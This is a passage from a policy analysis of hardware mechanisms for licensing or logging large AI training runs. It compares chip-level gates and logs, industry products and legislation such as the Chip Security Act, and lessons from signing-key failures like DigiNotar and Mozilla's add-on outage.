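The connection limit would have to allow for ordinary traffic. A hospital that sent 2,000 scans of 500 megabytes each to its cluster every day would need an average of about 93 megabits a second, less than 1/70,000 of the rate at which an H100 can exchange data with its neighbors. It would need more during working hours, so Petrie and colleagues' suggestion of averaging the limit over several days would help. They would also exempt encrypted backups that only the same cluster could read.

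Even this slow connection might be too fast if training over ordinary internet links keeps improving, because 29 clusters of 1,000 chips together have as much computing power as the cluster in the 100-day example. The regulator would need to keep a register of how many small clusters each owner had.

The cluster must also keep working after repairs without a new license. Chips in a small cluster would identify one another using a stored table of public keys, which might not include a replacement chip made after the table's last update. A hospital would need some way to add the new chip while the licensing service was down.

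Security flaws are the hardest problem. The baseline protects owners only if nobody can take it away, which also means nobody can force them to install a fix. A hospital would probably install one willingly, but a dishonest developer could keep the flawed version and deliberately let its license expire. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early devices and suggest adding it later.

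### Who may change the rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small group of approvers, probably major governments, has the power to change the rules. All of them must sign each new version of the firmware. Each version works for a limited time, such as three months, after which the chip needs a newer version or an extension. A majority of the approvers can sign an extension, so no single approver can stop every chip by refusing to cooperate.

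Three months is long compared with a training run. The cluster of 29,000 could do 9 × 10^25 operations before it had to accept a new rule. A shorter period would solve this but would make a lapse by the approvers more dangerous. If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could agree to a stricter rule for everyone and secretly extend the old one for itself.

A domestic law might divide the power among a regulator, the chipmaker and an independent body. Petrie and Aarne would also let the number of required signatures vary with the kind of change. For example, raising the limit from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 could be routine, while giving a logging device the power to stop chips could require everyone's consent.

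### Turning a log into a gate

An interlock installed for logging already sits where it could block data, so a firmware update alone might turn it into a gate. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that if chips needed regular updates to keep working, owners might have to accept increasingly restrictive rules.

The open design of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would let owners examine an update before installing it. This would protect them well against a hidden off-switch, but not against one they can see in an update they are required to install.

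Joint authorization works best when the approvers have different interests. Rival governments would be unlikely to agree on a rule that favored one of them. But within one country, the legislature could order the regulator, the chipmaker and any independent body to sign an update. An update can also change the list of approvers, so a group that agreed once could make the next change easier to approve.

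A permanent ban on certain updates would be a stronger protection for owners, but Petrie and colleagues think it is probably not feasible in early devices, because someone would have to define a term such as "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to detect one. They conclude that the best way to protect owners is to use the devices for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and without forced updates.

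That argument is convincing for a log. Petrie and Aarne explain that voluntary updates are enough because each signed statement identifies the rules it was made under. If an owner declined an update, the regulator could reject its records or fine it, but the chips would keep running. A legislature could still order owners to install a gate, but it would have to do so openly, and owners could challenge the order in court while they continued to work.

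Even if owners can refuse updates, a regulator could combine an unwelcome rule with an urgent security fix, and rollback protection would prevent owners who installed it from returning to the old version. A law that promised only logging should therefore require security fixes and new rules to be released as separate updates.

The owner could also insist on a device that physically cannot stop the chip, such as a power meter. A power meter would provide less reliable evidence than an interlock, which has direct access to the data. It also would not prevent the chipmaker from adding a gate through the chip's own firmware, as Petrie's 2024 licensing design would do.

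### Slow decisions and fast limits

*Resourced Authority*, the 2026 proposal for licensing AI agents, combines a flexHEG with periodic human decisions. Each period, people affected by an agent contribute money for or against it, and a formula gives many small contributions more weight than one large one. If the agent has enough support, an authority signs a license with a computing budget. The chip then checks every request against the remaining budget without contacting anyone. The budget is also limited by a separate safety ceiling, which no amount of support can raise.

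A training regulator could use the same arrangement without the vote. For the 10^26 run, it might issue three monthly licenses of 3 × 10^25 operations and a final one of 10^25. Officials could reconsider the permit three times during training, and a network failure between those dates would not stop the work. If a developer disagreed with a refusal, its chips would still sit idle, so it would be worth following the proposal's advice that a halt should be a "pause-and-review with due process."

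The proposal is a mathematical model. A chip can show which AI model ran and how much computation it used, but an auditor or court would have to decide whether the AI model had caused harm.

### What exists so far

In August 2024, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was not meant to provide full security. By April 2025, there was also a prototype that took detailed power measurements. These can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but they fall far short of a signed count for each model. The 2024 memo had forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari found none for hardware-enforced licensing the following April.

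Many of the parts exist separately. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest US government rating for tamper protection, but AI chips give off much more heat than these processors. As of April 2025, Nvidia offered an early version of protected computing for a single server, but a large training run needs thousands. The software firms Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of training, which could support a log but not stop a run.

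Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to build a working flexHEG would cost between $10 million and $100 million. If the device fitted easily into existing equipment, data centers could have it in two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it into new chips, those chips would displace older ones in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after the chipmakers started work. The designers aim to increase costs by only 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, or 5 percent where regulation requires the device. For the 10^26 run, which would cost about $125 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price, a 5 percent increase would be about $6 million.

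## What chipmakers have built, sold and refused

Chipmakers have sold processors that restrict one kind of work and others with features that need a signed license. Nvidia is about to require some customers to run monitoring software. No company has used these products to enforce a training permit, but the products show how parts of a gate or a log perform outside a laboratory and which kinds of control chipmakers will accept.

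### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up Nvidia's gaming graphics cards. Mining means repeating one calculation, called a hash, as fast as possible in the hope of a reward. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that cut mining speed by about half when it detected Ethereum mining. The limiter did not affect games. In May, Nvidia added it to newly made copies of three faster cards.

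Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining is the closest any widely sold product has come to a gate on AI training, because it recognized one kind of work and restricted only that. Nvidia's task was much easier than a training regulator's would be. Every Ethereum miner used the same public algorithm, which accessed memory in a distinctive way, while AI developers use many training methods and change them often.

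Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card), which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limiter. About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia released a test driver for software developers that accidentally included internal code that switched the limiter off on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it. In May the company started shipping a revised RTX 3060 that needed a newer driver, but this didn't affect cards it had already sold.

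A signature check could not have prevented this, because the driver came from Nvidia. A company issuing firmware for a training gate could make the same mistake.

Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

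Mining earned a card's owner a few dollars a day at most, but that was enough to attract skilled programmers because a method that worked on one card worked on many. The reward for defeating a training gate could be far larger. But the miners owned their cards and broke no licensing law by running them at full speed, whereas a company that defeated a legally required gate would have to hide this from inspectors and trust its engineers to keep quiet. The episode is therefore better evidence of how strong the lock was than of how a mostly law-abiding developer would behave.

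Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the limiter. It announced a separate line of processors for miners on the same day, and sold about $550 million worth of them in the fiscal year ending in January 2022. The limiter helped keep the two groups of customers apart, and Nvidia decided for itself which cards to limit and when.

### Intel's paid licenses

Intel On Demand, introduced in January 2023 with a new generation of Xeon server processors, came closer to the licensing part of a hardware gate. Some of these processors shipped with circuits that buyers had to pay extra to use, such as one that speeds up encryption and data compression.

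To activate a feature, the customer bought a license for a single processor from Intel or a server maker. The customer's software first loaded a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then a signed activation file. The processor used the certificate to check the file, and the feature became available after the server was switched off and on again. The processor could also produce a signed record of which features were active. Intel planned a second version in which customers would pay for metered use.

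These are many of the parts in Petrie's firmware design for AI chips: a signed file, a link to one processor, protected memory and a meter. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that much of the technology for controlling AI chips already exists, citing the "operating licenses" that some firms sell. According to Ansari, RAND similarly compared its own offline licensing scheme to Intel's product, which RAND considered commercially viable.

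Intel On Demand does not seem to have been popular. Reviewers and system administrators complained that Intel was charging customers again for circuits already inside a processor they had bought. Intel drew the same complaint in 2010, when it sold a $50 code that unlocked part of a cheap desktop processor, and soon dropped the offer. On Demand also gave software makers less reason to support the optional circuits, since they could not assume that customers had paid to turn them on. By late 2025, Intel had archived the public code for installing licenses, and it appears to have abandoned the program.

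Even if the product had succeeded, regulators would have learned little from it about licensing AI training, because buyer and seller both wanted the activation to work. A customer whose activation failed could complain, get a refund or choose another supplier. A regulator would sometimes withhold a license from a developer that badly wanted it, and the developer could not turn to another regulator.

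An Intel customer whose activation file didn't work still had an ordinary processor, but under RAND's scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid license would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, Meta's 67-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 18 years.

With On Demand, Intel showed that a company can issue signed licenses for individual processors and that the processors will enforce them. But Intel did not have to run a service that thousands of chips depended on for permission to keep working. On Demand also did not face determined attackers. A business customer would gain little by breaking into a processor to avoid a fee, and would risk losing its support contract.

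### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, the American dispute over chips has been about their location, which is the kind of information a log records. Smugglers have been sending restricted AI chips to China through other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has too few resources to track the chips through long supply chains, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

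Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a version on May 15, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate bill would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required exporters to report any chip found in the wrong place or showing signs of tampering.

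The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. The chip signs its reply so that another machine cannot answer for it. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 300 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

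Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined the policy question in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET estimates that tracking can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, since the center of Singapore is only about 15 miles from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It is also too imprecise to tell which of two data centers in the same city has a chip.

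The industry's main objection was that the technology was not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it, according to a Newsroom America report on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

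Lawmakers weakened the bill as it advanced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March allows a year instead of 180 days and makes location signals one of several options, along with periodic inspection at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner with something to hide could prepare for the visit. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then sent them to China. A location check after the inspectors left might have exposed the scheme.

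By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the bills for the first time. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Congress had not passed this defense bill as of December 4, but the act's prospects looked good.

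The act would not help much with training permits, because it covers chips sent abroad and a chip's location does not show what it is computing. It could still help indirectly. Shavit's inspections, for example, depend on an accurate register of chips, and regular location reports would show when a chip had left its registered location.

### Kill switches and backdoors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The proposal concerned location tracking, not shutdown, and was not yet law, but it had already caused Nvidia trouble with a large group of customers.

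Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a statement on August 5 that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that a control built into every chip would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer kept after the sale. But he did not object to monitoring and diagnostic software that customers knew about and had agreed to.

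The distinction is reasonable. If an attacker gains control of monitoring software that can only read data, the owner may lose secrets, but the attacker cannot use the software to stop the work. The single-point-of-failure argument also applies to a training gate, even if its designers publish the plans openly, but not to a location check that only reports a result.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act made much the same reply. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", agrees with it, and says that the bill forbids such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act "as requiring" a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department therefore could not use the act to demand a gate, but a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily,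 and Congress could require one in a later law.

The Center for AI Safety also argues that tracking would be good for business. If officials could find out where chips went, they could approve more exports without allowing more smuggling, and foreign customers would have less reason to buy Chinese chips. That would give chipmakers a reason to accept telemetry, though the strength of that reason depends on whether officials would actually approve more sales.

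### From optional to required monitoring

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. It is free and open source, and customers can choose whether to install it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists its main uses as mapping a company's chips, checking their condition and verifying their integrity with cryptography. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

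Nvidia then moved toward requiring the tool. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin, according to Voltgrid News.

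The company says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That would be enough for about six clusters the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but far from all the chips in use.

A training regulator would need an activity log with a count of operations that the chip's owner could not reset, and probably hashes of the model. Nvidia has not described either as a use of Fleet Intelligence. But customers can already use the tool to send signed information about their chips to a government auditor, and Nvidia could add other measurements later.

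The requirement also burdens honest customers. International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks. But its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. A developer waiting for a training permit might accept an activity log just as gladly if it shortened the wait.

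### What the companies gain and lose

These cases suggest that chipmakers accept telemetry for a government more readily than a shutoff that a government controls. The evidence is thin, because most of it concerns one company in unusual circumstances. Nvidia slowed down mining and Intel locked features when each company controlled the restriction and expected to profit from it, so the cases do not suggest that chipmakers object to restrictions as such.

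Nvidia did not welcome telemetry at first. In May 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China (quoted in The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). In December 2026, he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing the chips, Faisal reports. Bloomberg described Nvidia's new compliance program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

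Nvidia's announcement came the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, amid a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy that Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes. By then Nvidia also had less business in China to protect. According to Faisal, the company had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had made $2.4 billion in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

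Nvidia had resisted earlier restrictions on sales. In October 2025 the Senate voted to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, which Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called a setback for the industry's efforts to block the measure. Congress later left the measure out of that year's defense bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

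A regulator should therefore be cautious about a chipmaker's technical claims. The industry association called tracking potentially infeasible when a tracking law threatened sales, but a few months later its best-known member was requiring customers to use a tool that reported location. Nvidia's warning about kill switches also serves its commercial interests, since foreign buyers may avoid a chip that the US government can turn off, but the warning could still be right. Ansari, who does not sell chips, also considers the political objection to remote shutdown more serious than the technical one, because many countries would refuse to give anyone that power over their computers.

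A chipmaker might also agree to build in a gate if doing so let it sell to countries otherwise closed to it. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of large AI models and suggested that it might exempt such chips from some export controls. CNAS recommends a similar incentive. The chipmaker's American customers would not benefit unless the government offered them something else, such as faster permits.

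### How soon either design could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of technical readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or are in use, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Design it would serve | Ansari's rating |
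|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Log | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Log | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Log or gate | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training from weight snapshots | Log | Requires R&D |
| Cloud providers' power to refuse service | Gate | Currently deployable |
| Training licenses enforced by the chip | Gate | Requires R&D |
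| Off-switches built into the chip | Gate | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Gate | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

The strong versions of both designs get the same rating. Both need a meter that nobody has built, so a regulator can't count on having a secure log much sooner than a secure gate. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four years. If companies started in January 2027, they would finish development between mid-2028 and the beginning of 2031, and the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

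Both designs also have a simple form that needs no new chips. A regulator could ask cloud companies for their usage records, or order them to refuse large jobs from customers without a permit. Neither measure would reach developers that own their data centers, such as Meta. Ansari rates physical inspections as ready now, and inspectors at those data centers could compare what they found with the developer's records.

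A half-finished log would be more useful than a half-finished gate. With a cooperative developer, a log based on the H100's existing counters would save paperwork, and an inspector could check it against electricity bills, even though the owner could reset the counters. An equally weak gate would prevent very little, because a cooperative developer would apply for its permit anyway and a determined one could probably get around the lock. The cooperative developer would also lose working time whenever the licensing service failed.

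CNAS similarly recommends that the government start with mechanisms it could introduce immediately, such as checks on which country a chip is in, and fund research on the more demanding ones. It warns that a rushed design could force users to choose between security and usability.

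## Who holds the signing keys and what happens when they fail

Nvidia disabled its own mining limiter by accident, and a mistake with a signing key could do much more harm. Someone who stole the regulator's key could authorize a forbidden training run on any chip. If the regulator lost the key, it could no longer authorize lawful runs, and all of them would soon stop.

### The keys in each design

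A hardware gate depends on the regulator's license key. Gates and logging schemes both depend on the chipmaker's firmware key and on a separate key inside each chip, which signs the chip's readings or logs. A logging scheme may also have a server that collects the records and signs a dated receipt for each one.

| Key | If someone steals it | If it is lost or expires | If its holder misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
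| Regulator's license key | The thief can license any chip for any amount of work | Chips stop as their licenses run out | The regulator can halt lawful work or favor one company |
| Chipmaker's firmware key | The thief can sign firmware that ignores licenses or writes false logs | Chips keep running, but nobody can fix flaws or install a new license key | The chipmaker can add a hidden way around either design |
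| Chip's own key | Another machine can pose as that chip and sign false records | The chip cannot sign records, and a gate may refuse to renew its license | A chipmaker that kept a copy can forge the chip's records |
| Log server's key | The thief can forge or backdate receipts | New records have no receipts, but chips keep running | The regulator can sign a false receipt or withhold a true one |

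A stolen signing key is hard to replace. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so changing it means updating every chip. A developer using forged licenses would refuse the update. Embedded off-switches have the public key in their circuits, where nobody can change it, so one theft could end licensing for a whole generation of chips.

The firmware key is equally important to both designs. Petrie warns that even if nobody stole it, an attacker could persuade an employee of the chipmaker to insert a backdoor. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 can revoke a firmware key, but this also depends on the owner's cooperation. Remote attestation could expose the altered firmware if a protected part of the chip made the report.

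A thief gains much less from a single chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an owner can read a chip's key and copy it to another chip, the second chip can answer location checks in place of the first. But to falsify the records of a 29,000-chip cluster this way, the owner would have to extract 29,000 keys.

The designs differ most in whether training continues after a key fails. If a regulator lost its license key, chips with 6.8-day licenses and no spare licenses would all stop within a week. If a logging key failed, the chips would keep running, but their records would be doubtful. A forger could hide an illegal run or frame an honest developer, and inspectors would have to rely on electricity bills and interviews until the regulator replaced the key.

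Logging loses this advantage if the chips must wait for a receipt from the log server before they continue, as in one version of Shavit's proposal, because an expired key on the server would then stop them too. The chips should instead keep running and store their records until the server is working again.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website or organization. Browsers worldwide trusted its signatures, and Dutch government services relied on them. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue certificates in the names of Google and other organizations. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Someone used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about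 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one used against Google's customers. The intruder had created that certificate on July 10, and DigiNotar revoked it 50 days later, on August 29 (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

The intruder at DigiNotar could sign files without stealing a key because some keys were already active in the company's hardware security module, a sealed device that signs files without releasing the key. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key, and the card for retail payment certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. A licensing service that issued a license every 20 seconds couldn't keep its card in a vault, so it would need other limits, such as a maximum number of licenses per permit.

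Of these cases, DigiNotar's is also the closest to a failed logging key. The company stored its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so they could not treat a missing entry as evidence that nothing had happened. If someone stole a log-signing key, inspectors would have the same doubt about every record since the theft, including those of honest developers. Sending a hash of each day's records to a separate server would at least protect records made before the theft.

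Poor records also made false certificates harder to find. The Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's list, and the company's online checking service normally returned "good" for certificates it had no record of. On September 1 DigiNotar changed the response for these certificates to "revoked". A regulator could make a similar check by comparing the licenses chips had used with those it had issued. Any extra license would suggest a stolen key, but the regulator could find it only if the chips reported their licenses.

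Withdrawing trust in DigiNotar hurt lawful users. Microsoft prepared an update that would block all of the company's certificates, but delayed it in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The government needed the time to replace its certificates. A Dutch minister warned that immediate withdrawal would disrupt or even block automated communication between computers (CIO Australia, *Dutch government struggles to deal with DigiNotar hack*). DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy that September, SecurityWeek reported.

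A regulator that discovered its license key had been stolen would face the same choice. It could reject the old key immediately and stop every chip that had no replacement license, or accept it for another week while owners updated their chips. In that week, a cluster of 29,000 H100s with forged licenses could complete about 7 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department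 alone. Microsoft ended the access by invalidating the key on June 24. Nine months later, after considering 46 explanations, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained it.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand and had no automatic warning about old ones. After a replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them. A licensing regulator could easily make the same mistake. If its first key change stopped several clusters, officials might put off the next one and leave an old key in service for years. Changes would be safer if the chips accepted both the old key and the new one for a few weeks.

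The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw meant it also gave access to business and government email. A regulator might use a less protected key for small university clusters, and a flaw in the chips' checks could let a thief use that key to license a much larger run.

The State Department discovered the theft because it had paid for extra logs of access to its mailboxes and written its own alert for unusual activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft for failing to detect the theft on its own and recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. Microsoft normally kept its logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than anyone can now show. A regulator should keep its records of issued licenses for at least as long as the chips stay in service.

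### Expired certificates at Oculus and Mozilla

A key can also cause a lockout without any attack. According to Sophos News (2018), a software certificate for the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset expired on March 7, 2018. Owners could no longer start the software they needed to use the headset. The expired certificate also blocked Oculus's usual way of sending updates, so the company could not send a fix that way.

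Oculus restored the service by about midnight, a co-founder said in PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users* (2018). Anyone whose software would not start had to manually download and run a repair tool, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Publishes Repair Tool to Patch Debilitating Rift Error* (2018). The company offered $15 in store credit to people who had used a Rift since the start of February.

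The following year, Mozilla let a certificate expire, which disabled most add-ons for its Firefox browser. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons, which did jobs such as blocking advertisements, depended on that certificate. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once a day, at different times, so some people lost them immediately and others hours later. Mozilla quickly sent browsers an instruction to skip the next check, which protected many users whose add-ons still worked.

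Mozilla began sending out a full repair in less than nine hours, and most users received it within another six to twelve. The repair could have been faster if Mozilla hadn't kept the main signing key in an offline security module. An engineer had to drive to the module to create a new certificate, and the team needed several attempts to get it right. Some users lost data, and others had to wait for a new version of the browser because they had turned off the feature Mozilla used to deliver the repair.

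According to Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, the Mozilla staff who ran the signing service knew the certificate was about to expire and had a replacement ready, but they thought Firefox did not check the dates of signing certificates. Staff who worked on the browser knew that it ignored the dates for individual add-ons, but may not have realized that it still checked the date of the shared certificate. The outage affected millions of users. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend testing computers with their clocks set to future dates, which chipmakers could also do before selling a gated chip.

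A similar fault that stopped license renewals for 21 hours would leave about 13 percent of chips without a valid license if licenses lasted 6.8 days, and about 88 percent if they lasted one day. Spare licenses would help only if the chips still accepted them, and the chips might reject spares that depended on the expired certificate.

Petrie's simplest firmware gate avoids this fault because neither its licenses nor its public key has an expiry date. But a stolen signing key would work on any chip until that chip's owner installed new firmware. Expiry dates limit the damage from theft but make an accidental lockout more likely.

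### The internet's key ceremonies

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, has one of the most carefully managed signing keys. Computers can verify the system's answers through a chain of signatures that begins with this single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses the key only at formal ceremonies.

The root key stays inside hardware security modules that have no network connection and can destroy it if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the people at a ceremony, who include staff from ICANN and the internet company Verisign, outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community. They sign the keys that the system will need for the next calendar quarter. The root key can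 then go back into storage while other keys are used day to day.

No volunteer can activate the DNSSEC root key alone. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that normal use requires credentials from three of seven officers, while recovering certain backup material requires five of seven other people. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists volunteers from many countries and several backup volunteers.

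Joint control has made the system slower to change. ICANN had planned to replace the root key in 2021, but the volunteers could not travel during the pandemic, according to the network operators' group NOG.FI. ICANN created a new key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the security modules were nearing the end of their life. It made another in 2024 and published it in January 2025. The switch was planned for October 11, 2026, which gave computers 21 months to add the new key to their trusted keys. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the reporting servers had adopted it, ICANN said.

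A licensing regulator could copy this arrangement by keeping its main key offline and using it four times a year to authorize a working key, which would sign licenses automatically. A stolen working key would expire at the end of the quarter, but by then the same 29,000 chips could have completed most of a 10^26 run. A safer ceremony would authorize 13 working keys, each valid for a different week, and store the unused ones in separate offline devices. The chips would need secure clocks to enforce the dates, and a missed handover between keys could stop renewals.

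### Requiring two signatures out of three

Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each license, or that a chip could require signatures from only a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. With three regulators, the chip could store each one's public key and check for two valid signatures. The regulators could instead use a threshold signature, which splits one signing key into three shares. Any two shares can produce a signature without anyone assembling the full key.

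Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance a year of having its key stolen, has a 1 percent chance on any day of being unable to sign, and wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound applications. If these events are independent, the choice of rule has large effects.

| Signatures required | Chance a year that a thief can issue licenses | Chance on any day that nobody can get a license | Share of sound applications refused |
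|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% | 27% |

A two-of-three rule is much better than a single key in every column. Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but licensing would stop for about 11 days a year, and any one holder could block an application. If one holder permanently lost its key under the two-of-three rule, the other two would both have to agree to approve any application, and the share of sound applications refused would rise to 19 percent until someone replaced that holder.

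Real holders are less independent than this estimate assumes. The pandemic kept the root key's volunteers all at home at once, and three regulators might buy security modules with the same flaw. If such a flaw had a 0.5 percent chance a year of exposing all three keys, the annual risk of theft would rise from 0.03 percent to about 0.5 percent. The holders should therefore use different equipment and belong to different organizations.

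The key holders could not review 425,000 licenses by hand for one 10^26 run. Instead, they could jointly approve the permit and have their own servers check each license against it. Each server would have to make the check itself, because a server that signed whatever another had signed would add almost no protection.

*Resourced Authority* treats the holder of the license key as the real governing authority and suggests dividing the key among parties such as a regulator, an escrow agent or representatives of the people affected. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licenses but not decide who receives them, because a chipmaker might approve a bad application to avoid the publicity of refusing it. O'Gara and colleagues consider the choice of issuer mainly a policy question, and list joint licensing systems among the open research problems.

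### Refusal, favoritism and foreign dependence

The rightful holder of a key can abuse it, however carefully it is stored. A government might refuse to license a developer whose executives had criticized it, or demand an unrelated concession in return for renewal. A gate makes such abuse easier than a log does, because officials could stop a lawful developer just by letting its license lapse, and the developer would have to go to court to get its chips working again. With only a log, officials would have to obtain an order and enforce it.

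Favoritism would be harder to prove. Officials could approve one company in two days and its rival in thirty, and give a plausible technical reason for the difference. If the regulator published how long each decision took, without the details of the model, courts and legislators could look for a pattern. Joint signing would also help, provided the keyholders did not all answer to the same minister.

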